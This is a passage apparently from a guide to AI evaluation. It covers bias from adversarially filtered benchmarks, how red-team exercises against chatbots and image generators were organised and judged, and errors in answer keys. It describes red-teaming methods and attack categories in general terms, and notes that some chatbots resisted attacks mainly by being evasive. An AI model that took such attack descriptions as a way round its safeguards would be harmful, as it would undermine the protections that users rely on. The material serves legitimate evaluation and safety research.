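Real models share many strengths, which narrows the gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. If the two models in the example had that correlation, the second would score about 37%, only 5 points ahead of the first. That is still enough to change the order near the top of many leaderboards.

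At the other extreme, a model that always gives the same answer to the same item will fail every item in a test made from its own failures. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the target model was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. It scored 0% on the resulting test, while the stronger model RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. The ranking reversed in the second round, when RoBERTa models were the targets. They scored 19.3% on that round's test, and the original BERT scored 28.9%. Guessing would have given about 33%.

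Selection also distorts comparisons between models and people. Kwa and colleagues point out that many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, contain problems chosen because leading models failed them. People tend to make different mistakes, so this selection lowers human scores less than model scores. A person who matched one of these models on the original pool could score much higher than it on the finished test.

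A developer can also mistake the same effect for progress. In the example, the model failed all 100 kept items when the evaluator selected them, but it gets 32 right on the next attempt without having learned anything. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports a real case, in which a small language model appeared to improve after its first round of training. The researchers had used the untrained model's answers to select the exam. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs drawn without this selection, the first-round gain disappeared, but most of the later gains remained.

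Faulty items are especially likely to survive the filter, because a model that answers correctly will "fail" any item with a wrong answer key. If 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and the model answers 95% of the others correctly, the filter keeps about 50 faulty items and 48 sound ones. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent failures from three benchmarks and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader.

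### How the writers change their questions

The formula assumes that the pool already exists, but in model-in-the-loop collection the model also affects what people write. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in a randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

The study randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups wrote five questions per passage, using passages from the same pool of 10,000. Each passage was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned $0.75 per passage, and those in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions, and the study cost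 about $50,000.

A different set of workers checked about 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded all of that person's work.

The bonus changed which questions people asked. Kaushik and colleagues compared samples of equal size, 1,130 questions each, drawn from the same passages:

| Sample | Questions starting with "when" | Questions starting with "who" |
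|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 148 | 220 |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 103 | 182 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 50 | 159 |

BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, and writers who noticed this moved on to other questions. The middle row separates the effect of the writers' behaviour from that of the filter. Writers who were trying to fool BERT asked 45 fewer "when" questions, and keeping only the successful questions removed another 53. So an evaluator who collects questions this way but skips the filter will still have an unusual set.

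Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarial questions make good training data. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on three earlier adversarial tests after training on questions that fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. On other tests, the ordinary questions were usually better training data. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six of them.

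These results are about training, so they do not directly show that adversarial tests are invalid. But they suggest that questions written to fool one model resemble those written to fool another more than they resemble ordinary questions. If so, a high score on an adversarial test may be a poor predictor of how a model will do elsewhere. The models are also from 2018 to 2020. Today's chatbots, which do not need thousands of example questions for each task, might respond differently.

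Evaluators can reduce the change in subject matter by giving writers something to start from. For Dynabench's task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, some workers edited a sentence from a real review, while others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences used more varied language.

### Do filtered tests rank models fairly?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied filtering without writing new items. They filtered four existing datasets separately with each of 18 models. For each filtering model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items, removed the items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining items.

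Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking depended heavily on which model was used as the filter. All but the very weakest models usually fell several places when used as the filter, and none rose.

Some of this instability is expected. If 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, and guessing would score 33%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. But luck alone would not make the filtering model fall so consistently.

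The filter also favoured disputed items. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each item, and they agreed less often about the items that survived filtering, especially when the filtering model was stronger. Some of those items may be hard but sound, while others are ambiguous or have the wrong label. Ranking models on them rewards those whose answers happen to match the majority label.

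Phang and colleagues found similar signs in Adversarial NLI and another set of questions that people had written to make models fail. This part of the study is much less conclusive because there were only two target models to examine.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to the whole approach, arguing that collecting a model's failures rewards other models for being different instead of better. In the earlier example, the second model leads by 18 points only because it makes mistakes on different items, few of which are in the test. A developer could even seek this advantage by avoiding the filtering model's training data. Filtering can also remove all the items that test a skill the filtering model has mastered, so the test no longer shows whether a new model has that skill.

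This objection is convincing when test results are used to rank models or to support claims about general ability. It matters much less to a developer looking for faults to fix, because a confirmed failure on the warfarin question is worth fixing however the tester found it.

### Evidence from newer models

M-GATE allows a partial check on models from 2025 and 2026. It excluded leading models from its panel of five so that the selection would not directly disadvantage the models most people wanted to compare. It then examined whether the selection had affected those models indirectly, through older or smaller related models on the panel.

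For each of the five developers, Burkert and colleagues selected the sentences that at least two of the other four developers' panel models had misjudged, since these would have qualified without the developer's own model. They rescored every model on this subset and compared the change in score for the developer's models with the change for everyone else's. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

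Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained about 0.07. The panel included Grok 4.1 Fast, but the xAI models that gained were Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, so a model can evidently lose points because an earlier version from the same developer helped to choose the items. The effect was close to zero for Google (0.02) and OpenAI (−0.01). For OpenAI, this may be because its panel model, GPT-4o, is much older than most of its models in the ranking.

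The selected sentences were also much harder than ordinary ones. Burkert and colleagues tested five model configurations on 541 valid sentences that they had left out of the benchmark:

| Model | Easier sentences | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
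| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.84 |

The best models can plainly recognise grammatical errors, although the benchmark alone might suggest that they barely can. But the comparison with the easier sentences exaggerates the difference, because the same selection set those sentences aside after at most one panel model misjudged each of them. A random sample of all the sentences would probably have given scores somewhere in between.

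GPT-5.5 High and Claude Fable 5 score almost the same on the easier sentences but differ by 0.18 on the benchmark. The check on OpenAI's models suggests that GPT-4o's place on the panel did not cause this gap. The gap may therefore reflect a real difference in how the two models handle difficult grammar, which would not have been visible on easier sentences.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, looked for bias more simply, by comparing 15 models from the five families used in filtering with three models from other families. This comparison cannot separate bias from ability, because the filtering families included strong Claude and GPT models that might have scored higher on any test. Rescoring the same models on different items, as M-GATE did, is more informative.

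### Ways to reduce the bias

The usual remedies solve different problems, and some widen the gap between models. The table below uses the earlier invented pool, with half the items at 20% and half at 80%. The other model is equally good on the full pool but has unrelated strengths.

| Rule for keeping an item | Filtering model's later score | Other model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 50% | 50% |
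| The model fails it at least once in ten tries | 48% | 50% |
| The model fails it on a single try | 32% | 50% |
| The model and a close relative both fail it | 24% | 50% |
| The model fails it five times out of five | 20% | 50% |

Repeated trials separate items that are hard for the model from those it failed through bad luck. If items are kept only when the model fails all five of five tries, almost every kept item is one of the harder ones, and the model's later score of 20% reflects its real ability on them. A retrained model is then less likely to seem better through luck alone. But the gap between the scores of the two equally good models grows from 18 points to 30.

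If writers can resubmit the same item until the model fails, they have an 89% chance of getting a failure within ten tries on an item that the model usually gets right. The evaluator then pays for many items that are hardly harder than the original pool. A good rule is to let writers revise an item as often as they like but to count only a fresh set of trials on the final version.

Filtering against several models spreads the penalty among them. Kiela and colleagues recommend combining models with many different designs. If the models are too similar, the effect is much like testing one model repeatedly, and models not used in the filter gain an even larger advantage. Phang and colleagues add that using several models would cost more and would not stop the filter from favouring disputed items.

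Adjusting the difficulty of a whole task is a milder form of selection than picking out individual items that models fail. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) revised each of its tasks until two models, one general and one specialised in reasoning, both scored below 70%. A task can meet this target and still contain many items that both models solve. This method also depends less on luck, because a score over many items varies less than a single answer.

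Excluding the filtering models from the ranking removes the most obvious unfairness, and Phang and colleagues advise against using those models to measure how hard the test is. However, the results for xAI show that other models from the same developers may also be at a disadvantage. If M-GATE had excluded all of these too, it would have had no models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Recording which models failed each item makes more sense, because anyone can then repeat the check on items chosen without a given developer's models.

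The most useful addition to a filtered test is a random sample of unfiltered items, scored separately. With 200 such items, an evaluator can estimate a model's accuracy on the original pool to within about 7 percentage points. For this sample to represent ordinary questions, some writers have to work without interacting with a model, like the third group in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. Otherwise, the sample will include too few questions that the model answers correctly.

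Bowman and Dahl suggest another way to compare models, which is to have people try to fool each one and record how hard it is to find a valid failure. For example, an evaluator could randomly assign 30 pharmacists to three chatbots, give each pharmacist two hours, and count the confirmed failures per hour. This avoids testing one model on items selected because another model failed them. The result depends on the pharmacists' skill, but random assignment makes the groups roughly equal in skill.

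### When models solve nearly everything

Filtering is most attractive when an ordinary test has become too easy. Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove a twentieth of the remaining errors, but they say that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many items. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor closer to 12, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. Even so, a test of 3,000 items would have to grow to more than 36,000.

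Removing solved items does not by itself make a comparison more certain. Suppose models A and B both answer the same 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and A gets 60 of the other 100 right while B gets 40. A leads by 96% to 94% on the full test and by 60% to 40% without the 900 solved items. The second lead looks far more decisive, but it rests on the same 20 extra correct answers. The shorter test does cost a tenth as much to run, and the evaluator can spend the savings on new items of similar difficulty, which would add evidence.

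This kind of filter is also fairer than keeping only the items that one model fails, because dropping an item that every model solves cannot change the models' ranking. *MMGist*, a recent example, dropped the items that most models solved or that hardly required looking at the image. This removed more than two thirds of its pool and left 7,262 items. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and the same three models at the top. The gap between the five best and the five worst models widened from 26.9 points to 32.3.

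To rank models, an evaluator should drop items that nearly all of them solve and keep items on which they differ, even if the evaluator's own reference model gets those right. Solved items on dangerous subjects should be kept too. If every current model warns against taking warfarin with co-trimoxazole, the item no longer helps to rank them, but it will still show whether a future version has stopped giving the warning.

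## Organising expert and public red teams

The crowdworkers who wrote Adversarial NLI could tell whether the model had failed by comparing its label with their own, but red teamers seldom have such a clear test. Whether a reply counts as a failure depends on rules written beforehand and on who reads the reply. Organisers therefore determine much of a red team's result before testing begins.

### Choosing the harms

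OpenAI starts with threat modelling, which means working out who could be harmed, how, and by whom or what. Ahmad and colleagues say that for GPT-4 it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and biased pictures. Staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early test results, and outside testers can then suggest others. But staff have already chosen the testers by then, and a panel of chemists and hackers is unlikely to notice that drug interactions have been overlooked.

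Organisers can instead let the testers help choose. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a challenge on cultural bias with participants from nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two online workshops before the event. Specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology gave examples of nine kinds of bias, in English and their own languages, and then voted on which mattered most in their countries.

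The organisers based their starting list of biases on an American benchmark. It omitted caste, which Indian participants put first, and Vietnamese participants explained that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. The final challenge had four broad categories and a fifth for anything specific to one country. The fifth category accounted for 9.5% of the successful attempts, many of which a fixed list might have missed.

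Testing for a new kind of harm may require different participants, because someone who recognises a regional stereotype may not recognise a leaked customer record. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the next event, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether AI applications leak data.

The harm being investigated also affects which version of the model to test. An organiser who wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a weapon needs an early version without safeguards, which shows what the model is capable of, though Ahmad and colleagues warn that the findings may be out of date by the time of release. Checking whether the safeguards would prevent that help requires a version close to release. Testing the finished product shows what users will face, but only after they have started using it.

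### Finding people who can recognise them

Anthropic ran one of the first large crowd exercises between November 2021 and June 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers to draw harmful replies from a chatbot. Some workers asked about weapons or illegal drugs, and the researchers did not know whether these workers could judge the answers. Useless instructions can look as alarming as real ones to someone who knows no chemistry. The researchers suggest bringing in specialist organisations, or letting crowdworkers mark the attempts that need an expert.

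OpenAI had scientists test how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect this kind of testing to become harder to staff, because people will need to know more to judge the responses of better models.

Some of the relevant knowledge comes from experience rather than training. *STAR* reports a Google DeepMind study from January 2024 in which 225 people attacked a chatbot in 8,360 conversations. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their fields. When the attacker had tried to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a group, members of that group normally judged the result. For comparison, people outside the group also judged some of these conversations.

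Members of the targeted group said that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. Outsiders said so in 38% or 39% of cases according to the paper's tables, although its text gives 30%. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the rates were about 50% for members and 40% for outsiders. The two groups hardly differed on stereotypes.

The researchers also had members of the targeted group make half of the attacks. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule 26% of the time and outsiders 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belonging to a group seems to have helped people recognise hate speech more than provoke it. An organiser who can recruit only a few people from a group should probably ask them to judge responses rather than make attacks.

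### How much freedom to give

Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a short list of example topics and otherwise let them choose their own approach. Each conversation was meant to last about four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to catch a failure.

The researchers kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, but this left a major gap in the tests: they saw no attempts to obtain malicious software, even though their models had been trained on Python code as well as ordinary text. They considered adding a sentence to the instructions that might have prompted some attempts, but decided against it because they did not want to be too prescriptive.

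*STAR* instead used a program to assemble each set of instructions from up to five settings: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for some rules, a group to target. This spread the attacks fairly evenly across groups, except where the researchers could not recruit enough people.

It also revealed a pattern that open instructions would probably have hidden. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of women of colour.

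Such detail requires many conversations. *STAR* had 15 possible targets, counting single labels and combinations of race and gender. Combined with two rules and three levels of pressure, these make 90 cells, and 100 conversations in each would total 9,000, more than the whole study collected. Even then, the margin of error in a single cell would be about 10 percentage points. Organisers who don't expect two settings to affect each other can skip most of these combinations and compare the totals for each setting.

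The paper adds that tight instructions may hinder specialists. A pharmacist who suspects a problem with blood thinners should be free to pursue it even if her instructions are about nutrition. Experts can use the generated instructions as a starting point.

The public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 fell between these designs, with organisers setting the tasks and participants choosing how to attempt them. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a post for the White House's science office, calls it the first public assessment of its kind. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, so anyone who tried them all had an average of less than two and a half minutes for each. That is long enough to find a common failure but too short for most slow, careful testing.

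OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary, which lists 2,244 participants, eight models and over 17,000 conversations. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports more than 165,000 messages, which is about ten per conversation. Many of the successful conversations were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The organisers concluded that innocent users could lead a model into a false answer by revealing what they hoped to hear.

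The conference's organisers changed the format a year later. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the new event as more procedural, with less emphasis on one-off prompts and more on simulating a realistic evaluation.

Prizes and points also restrict what testers do, even when the instructions do not. IMDA wanted short items for a later benchmark, so it limited each attempt to three prompts and gave 3 points for success with one prompt, 2 with two and 1 with three. Of the successful attempts, 86.1% took only one prompt. A single prompt can therefore be enough, but the share is weak evidence of how long ordinary users would take to encounter the same bias, because the scoring encouraged participants to stop early or start again.

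### Keeping a usable record

OpenAI asks red teamers to record the prompt and response, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm, its severity and the reasons for that rating. Testers can easily leave out the reasons, which are hard to reconstruct later. A developer learns little from a "high risk" rating unless the tester explains it, for example by noting that the reply recommended a dose that could kill a child.

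Developers can reuse good red-teaming records in later tests. Outside testers found that DALL-E 3 could produce misleading and sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI used some of their prompts as seeds for an automated test. GPT-4 wrote more similar prompts, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each one.

Organisers should also record failed attempts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 in which participants tried to get harmful pictures from five image generators using prompts that looked harmless. The contest website saved about 12,000 different prompts, including those that participants never submitted. Participants submitted about 1,240 of them, roughly a tenth, a share that nobody could have calculated if the website had saved only the submissions.

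NIST collected a rougher version of this information in its ARIA pilot by asking red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed. It also asked whether they had seen harmful behaviour outside the assigned scenario. This last question adds little work and lets testers report harms that the organisers did not choose to test. Automatic logs give more reliable counts of attempts and successes, because people forget failed attempts.

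A complete record is dangerous if it explains how to obtain dangerous material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strictly controlling who can read such findings. Secrecy can also be unfair because, as they point out, outside testers who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business.

### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

The person who made the attempt is the easiest judge to find. Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate their own success from 0 to 4, then had three other people review each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among all four was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Attackers apparently judged their attempts a little differently from the reviewers, who did not agree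 closely with one another either.

In *STAR*, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained why. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Overall agreement was still only 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

The explanations showed that the rules caused part of the problem. Some raters thought that a story depicting a stereotype also promoted it, and others did not. They also disagreed about whether to blame the chatbot when the attacker had pushed it hard. Organisers can settle such questions by having a few people judge the same 50 conversations before the main exercise and then rewriting the rules. This won't settle every disagreement, since people with different experiences may differ about what is hateful even when the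 rule is clear.

Adversarial Nibbler shows how much can depend on the choice of judges. Fourteen professional raters checked the submissions, five to each picture:

| Harm | Submissions in which the participant reported it | Reported by at least one rater | Reported by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

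A majority vote would have cut the bias category from 407 reports to 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds affect what they see as a stereotype, and they admit that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants. This probably explains part of the drop. But in *STAR*, matching the judges to the targeted group changed the results by only six or seven percentage points, so it seems doubtful that background alone explains all of it.

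Another possible cause is that participants saw up to 12 pictures for each prompt, while the raters saw only the one submitted. Twelve pictures of doctors who are all men suggest a bias that a single picture would not reveal. If this is the cause, organisers looking for bias should have judges review the whole set.

Judging also takes about as long as attacking. *STAR* spent 1,614 hours on attacks and 1,622 on ratings, or nearly 12 minutes per conversation for each task. An organiser who budgets only for attackers will be left with thousands of unrated conversations.

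When a red team works for a developer, the developer often makes the final decision about its findings. OpenAI's staff decide whether a finding falls under one of the company's policies and breaks it, and if no policy covers it, whether to write one. The developer has to do this at some point because it decides how its model should behave. But the results are less independent if the company alone decides which of the outside testers' findings count. Publishing the findings on which the testers and the company disagreed would help readers judge for themselves.

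### Do crowds find more varied failures?

A few participants often produce much of a public red team's work. In Anthropic's exercise, about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attempts. Some reused one sentence pattern, changing only a word or two, because they were paid a fixed sum for every five conversations. In Adversarial Nibbler, 88 people submitted pictures, and one of them submitted about 37% of the total.

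One way to express this is to ask how many equally active people would give the same chance that two randomly chosen attempts came from one person. If person $i$ made a share $p_i$ of the attempts, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The figure is at most 77 for Anthropic's crowd and at most 7 for Adversarial Nibbler. Quaye and colleagues reduced the busiest participant's influence on their analysis by including only a random sample of that person's submissions. They also multiplied each participant's score by a measure of how varied the submissions were, but one person evidently still dominated the contest.

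The same formula can measure the variety of topics. The *STAR* researchers took up to 4,000 conversations each from their own study, Anthropic's exercise, the DEF CON event and a set of chats that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They had a computer sort all of these into 20 topics. With $p_i$ as the share of conversations on topic $i$, the result would be 20 if every topic were equally common and 1 if there were only one topic. Their counts give:

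| Source of conversations | Effective number of topics | Share in its three largest topics |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON | 10.3 | 43% |
| Anthropic's crowd | 8.3 | 52% |
| *STAR* | 7.4 | 56% |
| Flagged by ordinary users | 7.3 | 55% |

DEF CON had by far the most participants, but it also set 21 tasks on subjects from cybersecurity to human rights, whereas *STAR* aimed many of its attacks at two kinds of harm. The organisers' choice of tasks explains these differences at least as well as the number of participants does. *STAR* concludes that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. The comparison with DEF CON supports this only loosely, because the DEF CON tasks were not very open-ended and the studies used different models.

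More worryingly, all three red teams largely missed the topics of almost half (49%) of the conversations that ordinary users flagged. These topics were advice and recommendations, software or images, and cases where the model was unable to respond, and they made up about 1% of the conversations in each red team. Some of the flagged conversations were probably annoying rather than harmful, and red teamers in *STAR* could not upload files as real users could. Even so, people told to attack a model evidently behave differently from its ordinary users.

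None of these figures shows that crowds find more varied failures than experts. They cover all attempts, including the many unsuccessful ones, and the comparison includes no recruited specialists. To test the claim, an organiser would have to give both groups the same model, task and time and compare the types of confirmed failure, perhaps with separate Good-Turing estimates of what each group had yet to find. The evidence so far suggests that organisers who want variety should set varied tasks and limit how much any one person can contribute, whether or not they use a crowd.

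### Do experts find more serious failures?

Singapore's challenge comes closest to a direct comparison. The 54 specialists met in person, and a larger group of 308 people took part online the following month. Trained annotators checked the replies that each group had flagged as biased:

| | Specialists | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted by annotators | 1,335 (60.4%) | 1,887 (60.8%) |
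| Accepted per person | 25 | 6 |

The specialists and the online participants were almost equally likely to be right when they thought they had found bias. On average, each specialist found four times as many accepted examples in half a day as each online participant did with twelve days available. However, the specialists had travelled to Singapore to take part, attended workshops and training, and competed in teams for points, while some of the online participants may have logged in once out of curiosity. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap is due to expertise.

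The annotators accepted any reply they judged biased enough, so a mild generalisation about a city's residents counts as much in these totals as a reply that could lose somebody a job. Many local people know regional stereotypes from daily life, so an equal acceptance rate on that topic cannot be expected to hold for virology.

Weaker evidence comes from Anthropic, whose staff tested the models informally and found kinds of successful attack that were missing from the crowd's 38,961 attempts. Ganguli and colleagues do not say how long the staff spent on this or how serious the results were. The staff were also experts in language models rather than in the subjects of the attacks.

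The main reason to use subject experts is therefore that they recognise failures a crowd may miss, as with the warfarin question. It is reasonable to expect them to find more serious failures too, but none of these studies had experts and crowds attack the same model and then rated the severity of their findings blind. Until a study does, an organiser can partly test this with the specialists' spot check of conversations in which the crowd noticed nothing wrong. If the specialists find nothing serious, the claim that experts find more serious failures looks weaker for that subject.

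### Why success rates cannot be compared

Readers naturally want to know which red team did best or which model is safest. The published rates cannot tell them:

| Exercise | Rate | Share of what | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, all types of test | 18% | definite judgements on whether an application broke its rules | calibrated annotators |
| Ganguli and colleagues | about 35% | all attempts | the attackers |
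| *STAR* | 45% | ratings of attempts at hate speech and stereotypes | members of the targeted group |
| IMDA, specialists | 60% | replies already flagged by testers | trained annotators |
| Quaye and colleagues | about 70% | pictures that participants chose to submit | professional raters |

The last two rates are high partly because participants had already discarded their failures. *STAR* and Anthropic counted all attempts, but an attempt was not the same thing in both. If each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply among $n$ is

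$$1 - 0.95^n$$

That gives 19% for four replies and 34% for eight, the number of replies Anthropic's workers saw in four turns with two replies each. It gives 56% for 16 replies, which is close to the average number of turns in *STAR*. The same model could look three times as dangerous just because testers kept talking to it. Real attackers also learn from each reply, so the difference could be larger.

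The measured rate of rule-breaking can change with how judges apply the rules, even when the model stays the same. In NIST's pilot, annotators found that an application had broken its rules in 29% of their definite judgements before calibration, and in 18% after they had agreed on how to apply the rules. The second set of judgements was smaller, so its mix of conversations may have been different, but the drop is a reason not to treat either figure as a property of the applications.

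IMDA's results by language need similar care. At the in-person event, 69.4% of the successful attempts used prompts in regional languages and 30.6% used English ones. Safeguards may well be weaker outside English, but these shares alone can't show it. If participants also wrote 69.4% of all their prompts in regional languages, the success rate would be the same for both groups, so a comparison requires the number of attempts in each language. IMDA also acknowledges that the participants' command of each language had some influence.

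Comparisons within one exercise are more reliable than comparisons between exercises. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random without telling them which they had, so differences in skill should roughly balance out. But the ranking still depended on the measure. When a separate model scored the conversations for harm, larger versions of the chatbots trained on human feedback were harder to attack, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The models that resisted best under both measures tended to do so by being evasive, which would be a poor result for a chatbot meant to help people.

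At DEF CON, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. This made it difficult for the organisers to compare companies fairly, because their products were at different stages of development. The released conversations did not name the companies, which made it harder for readers to rank them.

### Protecting the people who take part

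Red teamers have to think like people who want to do harm and then read the results. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, particularly to members of marginalised groups, and recommend informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support. *STAR*'s matching gives the most hateful material about a group to its members because they are best able to recognise it, but they are also the most likely to be hurt by it.

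Organisers cannot assume that volunteers are unusually resilient either. In *STAR*, about a third of participants reported anxiety and a sixth depression. *STAR* built in rest breaks and let people opt out of tasks. It also paid by time, at or above the local living wage, so nobody lost money by slowing down after an upsetting conversation, as they would if paid per attempt.

Ganguli and colleagues warned workers in advance and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers had more protection because they had to read conversations they had not written. They saw a short preview of each conversation and could skip it, and they could talk to each other and to the researchers in a shared chat channel.

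In an optional survey, the reviewers reported little negative emotion, and some said that the work was fun. However, the researchers sent the survey only to people who had completed ten tasks, so anyone who found the work unbearable and left earlier would not have received it. Organisers should also survey people who drop out, and repeat the survey some weeks later.

Websites like the one that hosted Adversarial Nibbler usually have participants check each other's entries, which saves money. Quaye and colleagues thought it unethical to require participants to look at other people's harmful pictures, so they paid professional raters who had access to support. The results for bias suggest that this safer arrangement reduced the diversity of the people checking entries.

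NIST avoided much of the problem by using harmless substitutes. Its red teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal the endings of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information, or give false travel directions, which stood in for confident falsehoods. Almost anybody can do this without distress, and the records are safe to share. But developers train their models to withhold dangerous information and have little reason to train them to withhold the endings of television series. A chatbot that gives away an ending may still refuse to explain how to make a poison, and the reverse is just as possible. Substitutes are therefore better for training red teamers and testing the procedure than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

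## Checking answer keys and graders

Answer keys contain mistakes, even though grading against a key seems to leave no room for the disagreements common among people who judge red-team conversations. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark.

### How wrong keys distort scores

Suppose that a share $e$ of a test's keys are wrong. A model has accuracy $a$ on the sound items, and on the faulty ones its answer matches the wrong key with probability $b$. Its expected score is

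$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

If 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time and matches a wrong key 5% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. The damage grows as models improve:

| Accuracy on sound items | Score | Share of apparent failures on items with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 49% | 37% |
| 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 99% | 80% | 96% |

Most of a weak model's failures are real mistakes. When a model is 99% accurate, nearly all its recorded failures come from faulty items, and an evaluator reading through them can easily dismiss the few real mistakes as more faulty items. Because of these items, even a perfect model would score only 81%, so developers might keep calling the test unsolved long after their models had solved it.

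If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong and every model is equally likely to match a wrong key, the ranking stays the same and the gaps between models shrink by a fifth. But some models can be more likely than others to match wrong keys. A model trained on leaked keys might match 90% of the wrong ones. If it got only 85% of the correctly keyed items right, it would score 86% overall and beat a more accurate model that scored 73%. A weaker model can also gain by repeating a popular misconception that the question's writer shared.

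The formula also works in reverse. Since a perfect model scores $1 - e + eb$, a score of $s$ implies that

$$e \le \frac{1-s}{1-b}$$

If $b$ is 5%, a model's score of 80% therefore means that at most about 21% of the keys are wrong. This limit can be used to check claims that a test is full of errors without extra work, but it is unreliable if the keys have leaked.

### Errors in established tests

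In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the best-known audit of MMLU, annotators read a subset of the questions, which became MMLU-Redux, and labelled each with the type of error it contained, if any. Where they could, they traced a question to its original source to confirm the error. Tracing is a good way to catch a miscopied answer, but it can't catch a mistake in the source.

The audit found a "nonnegligible" proportion of errors in MMLU, and found that they were hard to repair automatically even with the error types already labelled. The annotators suggested correct answers, but the audit did not substitute them for MMLU's own. That was probably wise, because it takes less knowledge to find a fault than to repair it. An annotator can notice that two options are both right without knowing which one the writer meant, or how to reword the question so that only one is right.

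*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised fifteen existing datasets to minimise wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and calls the results platinum benchmarks. According to the survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), this work showed that even the leading models of the time made simple mistakes on basic tasks, and that label errors had kept existing benchmarks from measuring reliability.

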